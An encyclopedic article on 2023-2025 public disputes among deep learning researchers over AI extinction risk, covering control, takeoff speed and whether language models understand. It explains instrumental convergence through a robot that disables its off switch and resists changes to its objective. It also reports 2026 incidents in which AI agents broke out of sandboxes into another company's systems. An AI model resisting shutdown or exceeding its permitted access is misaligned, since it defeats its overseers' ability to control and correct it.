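# Public arguments between deep learning researchers over AI extinction risk on social media, 2023 to 2025

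## The people, the platforms and the course of the dispute

Between 2023 and 2025, several leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argued in public over whether the technology could wipe out humanity. They argued mostly on Twitter, which its owner, Elon Musk, renamed X in July 2023, but also on Facebook and LinkedIn. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months newspapers and governments were discussing a question that had mostly occupied specialists.

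Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. In this technique, which underlies ChatGPT, a mathematical model loosely based on the brain, called a neural network, learns from large amounts of data. Journalists called the three men the "godfathers" of AI and sometimes added a fourth, Andrew Ng. In 2022 LeCun and Hinton both told the technology site VentureBeat that critics were wrong to say deep learning had "hit a wall". A year later Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI might end humanity, while LeCun and Ng thought the warnings badly overblown. Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came from outside the field, defended the warnings.

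### Extinction, existential risk and P(doom)

Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but kept people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe without an extinction. People use the shorthand "x-risk" for both.

Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, and most accounts of how AI might cause extinction involve it. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It can be much higher than the same person's estimate for extinction. For example, someone who gives a 5 percent chance to AI killing everyone, and a further 15 percent to AI taking permanent control while people live on, has a P(doom) of 20 percent.

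The participants often conflated existential risk with extinction. Ng (2023) used the wider term in the title *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* but asked only about human extinction. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control, which a reader could fear while sharing all of Ng's doubts about extinction.

### The participants

Hinton began his research on neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student at Edinburgh, according to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. He became a professor at the University of Toronto, and SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of AI risks* (2023) credits him with popularising backpropagation, the standard way of training such networks, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for a company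 that Hinton had founded with two students, and he worked there part-time for the next decade. He had become alarmed only recently, telling CBS in March 2023 that he had until lately expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 years or less. Two days after his departure from Google became public, he told a conference that humanity's survival was under threat once "smart things can outsmart us" and that he was not sure a solution existed, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (2023).

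Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, a research institute there. His contributions include an early attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh the parts of a text against one another, and work on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train by competing. He was the only one of the three prizewinners who never took a job with a large technology company. He told O'Brien that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic by temperament. The Effective Altruism Forum writer jai quotes a May 2023 blog post in which Bengio defined a "rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans", and that might endanger the species, so his concern included catastrophes well short of extinction.

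LeCun made his name at Bell Labs by developing convolutional networks that learned to read handwritten digits. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, the parent company of Facebook, and a professor at New York University. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that at a press event in Paris that June, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away and that engineers who found a design unsafe would simply not build it.

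Ng had the most varied career of the four. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) recounts that he co-founded Google's deep learning group, Google Brain, and the online teaching company Coursera, and was chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese company Baidu. By 2023 he was running the teaching company DeepLearning.AI and an investment fund, teaching at Stanford, and writing a weekly letter for the newsletter *The Batch*. He thought AI's effect on society was overwhelmingly good and could not see how it might kill everyone. All four were old friends, and VentureBeat reported that in the autumn of 2023 LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio as a reminder that "people can disagree about important things but still be good friends".

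Tegmark, a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worked mainly on cosmology before he turned to AI. By 2023 he was publishing technical papers on language models, the kind of system that underlies ChatGPT. He was better known in this dispute as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. He wanted governments to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

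Yudkowsky had no university post and no degree. He was lead researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and had worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Slashdot's *'Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down'* (2023) describes him as widely regarded as a founder of the field. He held the most extreme position of the six, as he expected that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like those of 2023.

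### How the platforms work

An ordinary post on X holds 280 characters, or about fifty words. Users can chain several posts into a thread, and since 2023 paying subscribers have been able to write much longer single posts. LeCun sometimes wrote at length. Futurism, a technology news site, described his October 2023 answer to Tegmark as a "lengthy post".

Anyone who sees a post can normally reply to it, and the reply appears underneath, where the original poster's readers will find it. A user can also make a quote post, which reproduces somebody else's post beneath the user's own comment. In an argument, a quote post goes out to the critic's followers, many of whom will read the criticism first and never look at the rest of the conversation. Readers can like any of these posts, and the number of likes is public.

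By default, X ranks posts by how likely it estimates each user is to like, repost or reply to them, rather than chronologically. In the ranking code that Twitter published in March 2023, a predicted reply counted many times more than a predicted like, so a post that provoked an argument could reach more people than one that users liked without replying.

The participants argued in public and wrote with their audience in mind. In a post on 29 October 2023, Tegmark addressed LeCun by his first name and in the next sentence thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission. The news site DailyAI reproduced the post.

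Facebook accepts posts of tens of thousands of characters and collects comments under each post, often among people who know one another. LinkedIn, a network for professional contacts, limits posts to about 3,000 characters. In April 2023 LeCun told Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, on Facebook that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson answered that Bengio had just signed a public warning, and that Hinton had called it "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Within six weeks of the exchange, both Hinton and Bengio had signed a statement about extinction. A reader copied the exchange into the comments on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (Mowshowitz, 2023).

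Some of the dispute was also on LinkedIn. Ng asked for replies on Twitter or LinkedIn to his June 2023 letter, and the arguments in October 2023 took place on X, LinkedIn, and several newsletters and blogs at once. The same people also met in person, notably at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023.

### The pause letter, the extinction statement and Ng's doubts

Two public documents in the spring of 2023 shaped much of the dispute. The first was the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories' concerns ranged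 from propaganda and job losses to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and a loss of control over civilisation. The letter does not use the word "extinction".

The institute counts 31,810 signatures, including Bengio's and Musk's. Hinton did not sign. LeCun and Ng opposed the pause and explained why in a joint online talk, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger, though he wrote in *Time* magazine that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium". No pause followed. Six months later Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian that many executives had privately wanted to pause, but that he had never expected their companies to do so because competition between them was too intense.

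The second document was a single sentence, whose signatories held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. No leader of Meta had signed when the Center published the statement.

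The statement explicitly mentioned extinction but proposed no particular policy, which made it easier to sign than the pause letter for anyone who feared extinction but opposed a pause. The chief executives who signed it went on building larger models. People could also sign the pause letter because they worried about propaganda or jobs, without believing that AI would cause extinction. So neither list of signatories can be used to count the researchers who expected AI to kill everyone.

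Ng replied to the statement in his newsletter the following week. He wrote that he greatly respected Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted the risks of bias, inaccurate output, lost jobs and concentration of power, but expected far larger benefits to health care, road safety and education. He also cited other critics. Christopher Manning, a Stanford specialist in language processing, had described a quiet majority of AI researchers who did not share the fear and thought the risks manageable. The linguist Emily Bender saw talk of doom as a distraction from harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and the journalist Matteo Wong had called it a decoy. The investor Marc Andreessen had described the fear as one of many moral panics about new inventions. Ng added that Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had given similar warnings about ten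 years before.

These are mostly reasons to distrust the warnings, and they leave open whether AI could kill everyone. A danger can distract people from other harms and still be real, and past panics over lifts and cars are weak evidence about a machine more capable than its makers. Ng seems to have recognised this. He wrote that he felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, that he was seeking out people who could explain how extinction might happen, and that he would report what they told him. He made the same request in a Twitter post that Lang (2023), in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*, copied to the forum LessWrong on 5 June. He reported back in the newsletter's Halloween issue that year, under the title *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*.

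### Chronology

The Future of Life Institute dates the pause letter 22 March 2023, but the letter became public a week later. Stein-Perlman (2023) linked to it in *FLI open letter* early on 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives the same date for Bengio's signature. News reports often put Hinton's departure from Google in May, but he had left the week before he confirmed it on 1 May, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* (2023). On Twitter that day, Hinton denied that he had left in order to criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

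There were two rounds of argument in the autumn of 2023. The first ran from 29 October to 1 November, around the opening of the British government's AI Safety Summit. The second came at the end of November, and Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined the AI company Mistral, briefly took part. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of both deep learning and LeCun, described the second round in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* (2023), which was online by 27 November. He listed its subjects as whether deep learning systems understand anything and how governments should regulate AI.

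In 2024 the argument moved to California's bill SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. During the American holiday weekend at the end of May, LeCun quarrelled with Musk over Musk's company xAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024). Extinction came up only in passing. Gizmodo noted that LeCun mocked Musk for claiming, among other things, that AI will kill everyone.

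In August 2025 Hinton proposed building something like a maternal instinct into AI, and LeCun responded on LinkedIn. In October the Future of Life Institute released a Statement on Superintelligence, though the institute dates it 22 September. Its signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

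| Date | Episode | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | The pause letter becomes public | Open letter, Twitter |
| April 2023 | LeCun and Yudkowsky argue over whether people can control advanced AI | Twitter |
| April 2023 | LeCun and Aaronson argue over what Bengio and Hinton believe | Facebook |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton confirms that he has left Google | *New York Times*, Twitter |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction risk | Open statement |
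| Early June 2023 | Ng publicly doubts that AI could cause extinction | Newsletter, Twitter, LinkedIn |
| 29 October to 1 November 2023 | Tegmark, Hinton, LeCun and Ng argue over extinction risk and lobbying | X, LinkedIn, newsletters |
| Late November 2023 | Hinton, LeCun, Ng, Tegmark and O argue over understanding and regulation | X |
| February to September 2024 | Researchers take sides over SB 1047 | X, open letters, press |
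| Late May 2024 | LeCun and Musk quarrel over xAI | X |
| August 2025 | LeCun responds to Hinton's "maternal instinct" proposal | LinkedIn |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute releases the Statement on Superintelligence | Open statement |

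## Can people simply design AI not to take over?

LeCun dismissed the danger of extinction mainly because he thought people would decide what AI systems try to do. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to make the systems reliably pursue the goals people chose. They argued about this on Twitter in late April 2023, and LeCun was still defending much the same view in October 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents.

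### The exchange of April 2023

LeCun told Yudkowsky to stop scaremongering, because it was already hurting people and might get some of them killed. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who pushed AI past human intelligence was risking lives, and that LeCun could deny this only by relying on debatable assumptions. LeCun answered that Yudkowsky was accusing people of a future genocide on ridiculous grounds. He thought some readers were becoming depressed and others might turn violent. Another user recalled that when a podcast host asked for advice to high-school students, Yudkowsky had told them not to expect long lives.

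Yudkowsky said that LeCun, as a senior employee of Facebook, had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. But his main argument was that if an asteroid were falling towards the Earth, students' distress would be no reason to keep quiet about it, so the question was whether the asteroid existed. LeCun replied that it did not, and that talking about it would depress people for nothing.

LeCun and Yudkowsky also discussed how to control an advanced AI. LeCun wanted systems that check their actions against explicit objectives while they run, which he thought would guarantee that their behaviour matched those objectives. People would still have to choose objectives that fit human values, but he thought this was easier than Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky had never doubted that a very intelligent system would be good at pursuing its objectives, whatever they were. He thought the whole difficulty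 was getting the objectives inside the system to match what people want.

LeCun responded that humanity had long experience of setting objectives for superintelligent entities, since people had written laws to direct group behaviour for as long as they had lived in groups, and corporate law was the modern version. Yudkowsky objected that LeCun was staking everyone's life on assumptions, including that AIs would be as friendly to people as the humans in a corporation are. He also doubted that corporations were superintelligent in the way that mattered.

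### LeCun's argument as a set of premises

LeCun never set out his case formally, but his posts and talks contain five premises:

1. An AI system would try to dominate or destroy humanity only if somebody designed it to.
2. People will design AI systems not to.
3. Intelligence does not by itself bring a wish to dominate.
4. Nobody can engineer safety for human-level AI until a plausible design for it exists.
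5. If developers cannot make a design safe, they will not deploy it.

If both claims about design are true, the argument's conclusion follows from them alone. The claim about deployment is a fallback in case designers try to build an obedient system and fail.

LeCun applied the claim that a dangerous system would need a dangerous designer even to harm caused by negligence. In a post from the same weeks, he called it "preposterous" that intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over, or would destroy humanity through negligence, and wrote that "they would have to be specifically designed to do so". This is hard to accept for negligence, because engineers have to work to prevent bridges from collapsing even though nobody designs them to collapse. Yudkowsky expected people to build a power-seeking machine by accident rather than on purpose, while trying to build something useful.

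### Instrumental convergence and the coffee robot

The best-known account of how such an accident could happen is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. LeCun argued about it on Facebook in 2019 with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell's example was a robot that fetches coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

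Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it can disable the switch without a penalty, its expected score rises to 1, so a robot that maximises its score will disable the switch. The result is the same if the errand is to post a letter or water a plant, which is why researchers say the means converge.

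In a reply to Russell, reproduced by the French site Parlons Futur, LeCun wrote that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself and "you can turn it off". He added that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and rather incompetent not to provide a way to add new safeguards if it misbehaved in unforeseen ways.

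The point about turning the robot off afterwards is correct for a single errand but much weaker for a standing task. If the robot has to bring coffee every morning for a year, and each morning there is a 1 percent chance that somebody switches it off for good, it will deliver about 96 coffees on average. With the switch disabled, it will deliver 365. Disabling the switch therefore gains nearly 269 coffees, compared with a hundredth of a coffee for the single errand. Companies mostly want AI for long, open-ended work, such as running a business process or doing research, so the standing task is probably the better model.

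The designers can remove the incentive to disable the switch by subtracting 300 points for doing so. But the robot could still lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, and it would lose no points for this unless the designers had thought of doors. LeCun answered that the designers would then add a rule about doors. This works if they notice the problem in time and the robot lets them change its objective. A robot that scores plans by its current objective has a reason to prevent the change, because the new rule would lead it to deliver less coffee.

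So Russell's example refutes the claim that a machine would resist control only if someone deliberately designed it to, but it doesn't show that real systems will resist. The robot in the example maximises a fixed score, can foresee the effects of its actions, and can interfere with the switch. LeCun could deny that the systems people build will have any one of these features, and his own proposal for safe AI depends on getting the score right.

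### Einstein and the wish to dominate

LeCun often treated the fear of takeover as a mistake about psychology. In his April 2023 talk with Ng, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, he cited "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he had written four years earlier with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. He and Zador argued that a creature will dominate only if it is motivated to. Humans have this motivation because they are a social species, and solitary species do not. AI systems did not evolve in social groups, so they would have it only if people put it there.

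That autumn, Futurism reported, LeCun argued that if intelligence were enough to make people want to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful, but Einstein was neither. In December 2023 LeCun added Richard Feynman, Leonhard Euler, Niels Abel and Kurt Gödel as examples on X. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he expected humans to remain the dominant species and AI to be a superintelligent collaborator that took its goals from people.

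The example shows that intelligence and ambition are separate in human beings, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine will start craving power once it is clever enough. But instrumental convergence does not require craving. The coffee robot disables the switch because a working switch lowers its score. Einstein had no wish to rule anyone, but he sought influence when he wanted something that only a government could do. In 1939 he signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs because he was afraid Germany would build them first.

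Einstein was also one man who had to sleep and could not copy himself, so his failure to become powerful is poor evidence about what a much more capable system could achieve if it tried.

In April 2023 LeCun also endorsed a list of points by Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University. Togelius thought that all intelligence is specialised and that being clever does not immediately make something able to take over. One of his points was that a very stupid but specialised entity can kill a much smarter one, as a virus can kill a person. By that reasoning, people might be able to defeat a superintelligence with a narrow weapon. But viruses became good at infecting humans through an enormous number of failed attempts, and people could not count on getting many attempts against a superintelligence. The example also suggests that an AI would not need to be brilliant in every way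 to kill many people.

A system that dominated humanity might still leave it alive. One reader of the April thread compared people to rhesus macaques, which have survived alongside humans for thousands of years because humans have better things to do than exterminate them. Another replied that humans could still wipe out macaques by accident, for instance in a nuclear war, and that AIs might eventually want the whole planet's materials. The comparison is a reason to think extinction less likely than a permanent loss of control, but it offers little reassurance about the loss of control itself.

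### Objective-driven AI

LeCun agreed that the AI of 2023 was not safe. At a Meta event that June, he said people imagined catastrophes because they had language models in mind (Fortune, 2023). "They say it's not safe. They are right," he told the audience, but he said language models were not the future and predicted that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years.

LeCun had a mathematical argument against language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off every correct path, an answer of *n* tokens has a probability of (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> of being correct. If *e* is 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and an answer of 500 tokens has less than a 1 percent chance. LeCun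 concluded that more training could make *e* smaller but could not solve the problem.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one, but neither assumption is true in general. In the spring of 2023, researchers had GPT-4 examine and revise its own code, and its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 67 to 88 percent.

LeCun called his alternative objective-driven AI. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he described the aim as systems that can learn, reason and plan, "yet are steerable and safe". In his design, a perception module estimates the present state of the world, and a world model learned from data predicts how a given series of actions would change that state. Cost functions score the predicted results. Before acting, the system searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.

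If *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the predicted state after *t* steps and the plan has *n* steps, the system looks for the actions that minimise

*T*(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *G*<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here *T* measures how far the final state is from completing the task, and each *G*<sub>*j*</sub> is a guardrail that adds a penalty whenever a predicted state breaks a rule. For a kitchen robot, *T* might be zero when the coffee is on the table, and one guardrail might add a very large penalty if the robot swings a knife near someone. A language model doesn't check predicted states against guardrails. Its developers instead train it on examples of good behaviour and hope that it behaves similarly in new situations. LeCun's system would apply its guardrails every time it acted. In his October 2023 reply to Tegmark, he argued that such systems would be controllable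 because people set the guardrails.

The proposal addresses part of the problem, since engineers could inspect the objectives, change them and test them separately. Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, thought that if this design became the standard, safety work would resemble work on self-driving cars, where people can understand and debug each component but have to test extensively how the components interact with a varied world.

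However, the guardrails score predicted outcomes, so they can fail when the predictions are wrong. A rule against harming people also needs a way to recognise harm in a predicted state, which the system would probably have to learn from data, with some errors. Planning makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose a guardrail catches 999 out of every 1,000 harmful plans. A system that picked at random among the plans that passed would seldom pick a harmful one. But a system that searches for the plan that best achieves its task will pick a harmful plan the guardrail missed whenever causing harm makes the task easier. The better it is at searching, the more reliably it will find such plans.

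In late 2023 LeCun wrote that AI systems are "white boxes that we design" and are therefore much easier to align than people or animals. This is true of the cost functions that engineers write by hand, but much less true of a learned world model, whose contents are as hard to read as those of any large neural network.

Hinton came closer to LeCun's view in August 2025. He told a conference in Las Vegas that people should stop trying to keep superintelligent AI submissive and should give it something like a maternal instinct, because a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what he had recommended for years. He wrote that AI systems should have hard-wired objectives and guardrails, which would function as instincts do in animals. He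 named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

Hinton compared a safe superintelligence to a mother, who cares for her baby but does not obey it, because he did not expect obedience to last. LeCun wanted AI to be both caring and obedient. They agreed that the right drives would make a superintelligence safe, and that people would have to build those drives in. Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this. LeCun thought he knew the outline, but nobody has written a cost function for empathy that would withstand a determined search for loopholes.

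### Corporations and the law

LeCun had already made the comparison with law in 2019, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. He argued that people already design objective functions for one another, because a law changes the consequences of behaving in a certain way. A fine for dumping waste, for example, works like a guardrail in a factory owner's objective. In the April 2023 thread, he extended this to corporations, which can do things no individual could and mostly obey the law.

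Critics of the comparison soon brought up the East India Company, an English trading company founded in 1600. Daniel Eth, an AI researcher, pointed out that early experiences with large corporations had not gone well. The company raised its own armies and came to rule much of India. Parliament started to regulate it seriously in 1773, but the British government did not take over its territories until 1858.

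Both sides can use this history. The law eventually brought the company under control, which is how LeCun expects societies to deal with new technology. But that took 85 years, during which millions of Indians lived under the company's rule, and legal control worked because the British state remained stronger than the company. If an AI system became stronger than every government, nobody could pass the equivalent of the 1858 act. Another critic mentioned oil companies that had concealed what they knew about climate change, pursuing their objective at the expense of nearly everyone while staying mostly within the law.

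Law also controls corporations through the people in them. Directors can go to prison, employees can report crimes, and most of the staff would refuse to take part in a mass killing. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes how legal systems gave corporations legal personality partly to make them accountable, and argues that neither this reason nor an appeal to moral worth yet justifies doing the same for AI. A court can fine an AI system only if the system owns something, and the fine will deter it only if losing money would hinder its objective.

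Yudkowsky disputed a different part of the comparison, the idea that a corporation is superintelligent. He granted that all of Meta's employees, armed with spears, could overrun one defender with a spear, but he did not think brilliance adds up in the same way. His example was a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a large internet crowd that voted on its moves with help from several strong players. "Humans really scale very poorly," Yudkowsky wrote, and he was not sure that all of Meta's staff together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann "for brilliance in every dimension".

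One reader thought chess was an unrepresentative task, because a player makes one move at a time from a short list, so extra people mostly get in each other's way. Many people can build electric cars or write software in parallel, and their results add up roughly as an army's do. Another reader answered that the benefit of adding people depends on whether a task needs breadth or depth. A company can do some things a thousand times faster than one person, but it finds clever legal loopholes only about as well as its best lawyer does.

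The comparison with corporations offers little reassurance because a company surpasses individual people in breadth but not much in depth. Regulators can usually follow what a company is doing, because none of its plans is much cleverer than what its cleverest employee could devise. An AI that surpassed every human in depth could make plans that no regulator would understand, so experience with corporations is of little help in working out how to govern it.

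### Safety before there is a design

In the same talk with Ng, LeCun argued that it was too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe. He asked how anyone could design seatbelts for a car that did not exist, or safe jet engines before the invention of the aeroplane. On Twitter he compared discussing AI safety to discussing airliner safety in 1890. He wrote that people were "discussing the sex of angels" as long as nobody had a half-credible design.

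He expected AI to become safe the way cars did. The first cars had poor brakes and no seatbelts, and there were no traffic signals. Engineers and governments fixed these problems as accidents revealed them. Developers would likewise try an AI system on a small scale, fix what went wrong and then release it more widely, and regulators would set standards for the finished products.

This method works only if people can notice and survive the accidents. Ng came close to saying so in the talk. He approved of the precautions biologists adopted at the 1975 Asilomar conference, before any disaster had happened, because an engineered pathogen might escape and even the most powerful governments cannot switch one off. He thought AI was different because governments can make companies shut down their servers. So Ng accepted that some technologies need safety measures in advance, and his disagreement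 with Yudkowsky was about whether a superintelligence would be more like a car or a pathogen.

LeCun's argument also counts against his own optimism. If nobody can say anything useful about a machine's safety before its design exists, nobody can say that making it safe will be easy. He partly accepted this. In one post he claimed that alignment would be manageable and less difficult than many people thought, but added that this was "mere speculation" until a design for human-level AI existed.

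### How much warning, and would anyone stop?

LeCun expected developers to abandon any design that proved unsafe. Digital Trends quotes him telling the BBC in June 2023 that even a very advanced system would run in a data centre "with an off switch".

He held this view because he rejected the idea of a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence so fast that people cannot react. He called it "utterly impossible". According to 21st Century Chronicle, he told the same BBC briefing that it was ridiculous to imagine scientists turning on a system that would take over the world "within minutes". He said progress would be gradual, and researchers might first build an AI as capable as a rat, which would not take over the world.

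Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, commented under a transcript of the April thread on LessWrong. He wrote that the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably institutions like Meta would stop building AI if they could not make it safe, not about corporate law or the general arguments for risk. He thought technical experts should concentrate on warning, since few people outside the field shared LeCun's confidence that companies would stop.

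Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would take off. He found Yudkowsky's description of a very hard takeoff "crazy", but he thought "utterly impossible" was too strong, and he put the chance of a takeoff lasting months above 10 percent. The two had debated this before, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the speed matters. In a slow takeoff, people would have time to test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board, although competition between many companies and countries would make events hard to steer. In a fast takeoff, they would have little warning.

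Gradual progress would help LeCun's case, but less than he supposed. A rat-level AI may leave its off switch alone because it does not understand what the switch is for. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a system that understands the switch and could disable it would behave. Developers would need tests to distinguish an AI that accepts control from one that cannot yet resist it.

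The claim that developers would stop is weaker still. Ng argued in the joint talk that asking laboratories to slow down was not practical because companies and countries were competing. If competition makes a six-month pause impractical, it will also make it hard for a company to abandon a profitable system when some of its engineers are worried. An off switch has limits too, because a company that publishes a model's weights, as Meta was doing with some of its models, cannot switch off the copies that run on other people's computers.

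Christiano also noted that "we will see the threat and stop" is a very different position from "there is no threat". Anyone who holds the first position has good reason to support measuring dangerous abilities and building institutions that can halt a project. LeCun supported regulating products, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but opposed regulating research and development.

### The rogue agents of 2026

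In 2026, AI agents acted outside their developers' intended limits in several incidents, and in July agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun, who had left Meta by then, called the incidents "totally preventable" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do, but their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

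He had some support for the diagnosis. Forlini notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also blamed OpenAI's management, and that a safety researcher at OpenAI had named poor cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. The failures were also survivable, as LeCun's account of trial and correction requires, because developers can repair a sandbox.

But LeCun's explanation fits badly with his earlier premises. If the agents were only doing what people had asked, then systems that nobody designed to be hostile broke into another company's computers in the course of a task. This is a small-scale version of the kind of accident Russell's coffee robot illustrates. In 2019 LeCun thought that only incompetent people would build powerful machines without proper safeguards, but in 2026 he accused some of the leading laboratories of roughly that. The incidents count against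 assuming that developers will build good safeguards just because it would be foolish not to, though they do not show that a superintelligence would escape control.

LeCun can still reply that these were the wrong kind of AI. In a May 2026 interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, he argued that language models cannot plan or predict the consequences of their actions, which they would need to do for guardrails to work. His new company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). Until one of those models can do the work of a general-purpose agent, nobody can test whether its guardrails hold better than the sandboxes did.

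## Do language models understand, and does the danger depend on it?

LeCun argued in 2026 that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions, repeating a point he had made to Hinton three years earlier. On 25 November 2023, Hinton asked him on X whether he thought the models understand what they say. LeCun answered by listing what was missing "to reach cat-level intelligence (never mind human level)", namely world models and the ability to plan and reason. He later reposted his answer with a short summary, which is preserved in a collection of his posts on Hugging Face.

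Marcus remarked in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* that Hinton had engaged politely with LeCun, although the same month Hinton accused LeCun of giving too much weight to his own opinion. In Arize's *Disagreement on LLMs*, a forum user summed up the dispute by saying that LeCun thought the models mostly regurgitate their training data, while Hinton thought they have a deeper understanding of the world. This summary slightly misses LeCun's point, because a system can do much more than repeat its training data and still be unable to plan.

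### Hinton's case that the models understand

Hinton's main argument was that a system can become really good at predicting the next word only if it understands the text, so training it to predict well is "actually forcing it to understand". The statistician Andrew Gelman quoted this argument a week before the exchange, in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023).

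The next word after "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the suitcase was too" is probably "small". If the sentence had said "because the trophy was too", the next word would probably be "big". Counting which words usually follow "was too" cannot distinguish the two cases. A program that reliably gets new sentences of this kind right seems to need some representation of sizes and of what fits inside what.

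Gelman disagreed, saying that he himself spends a lot of time in research meetings doing "glorified autocomplete". If an expert can give useful answers on autopilot, useful answers are weaker evidence of understanding than Hinton supposed. But Gelman's automatic answers draw on decades of learning statistics, so his example does not show that a system could answer as well without any understanding.

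Marcus objected that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Hinton had said in a talk in October 2023 that neural networks store numerical weights and no text, and that Marcus did not know how they work. Marcus replied that they can still memorise. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* gave a hundred examples in which ChatGPT reproduced long passages of its articles. Hinton was right about the weights, but a network can reproduce text from them, much as a music player can reproduce a song from a compressed file.

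### Three meanings of "understand"

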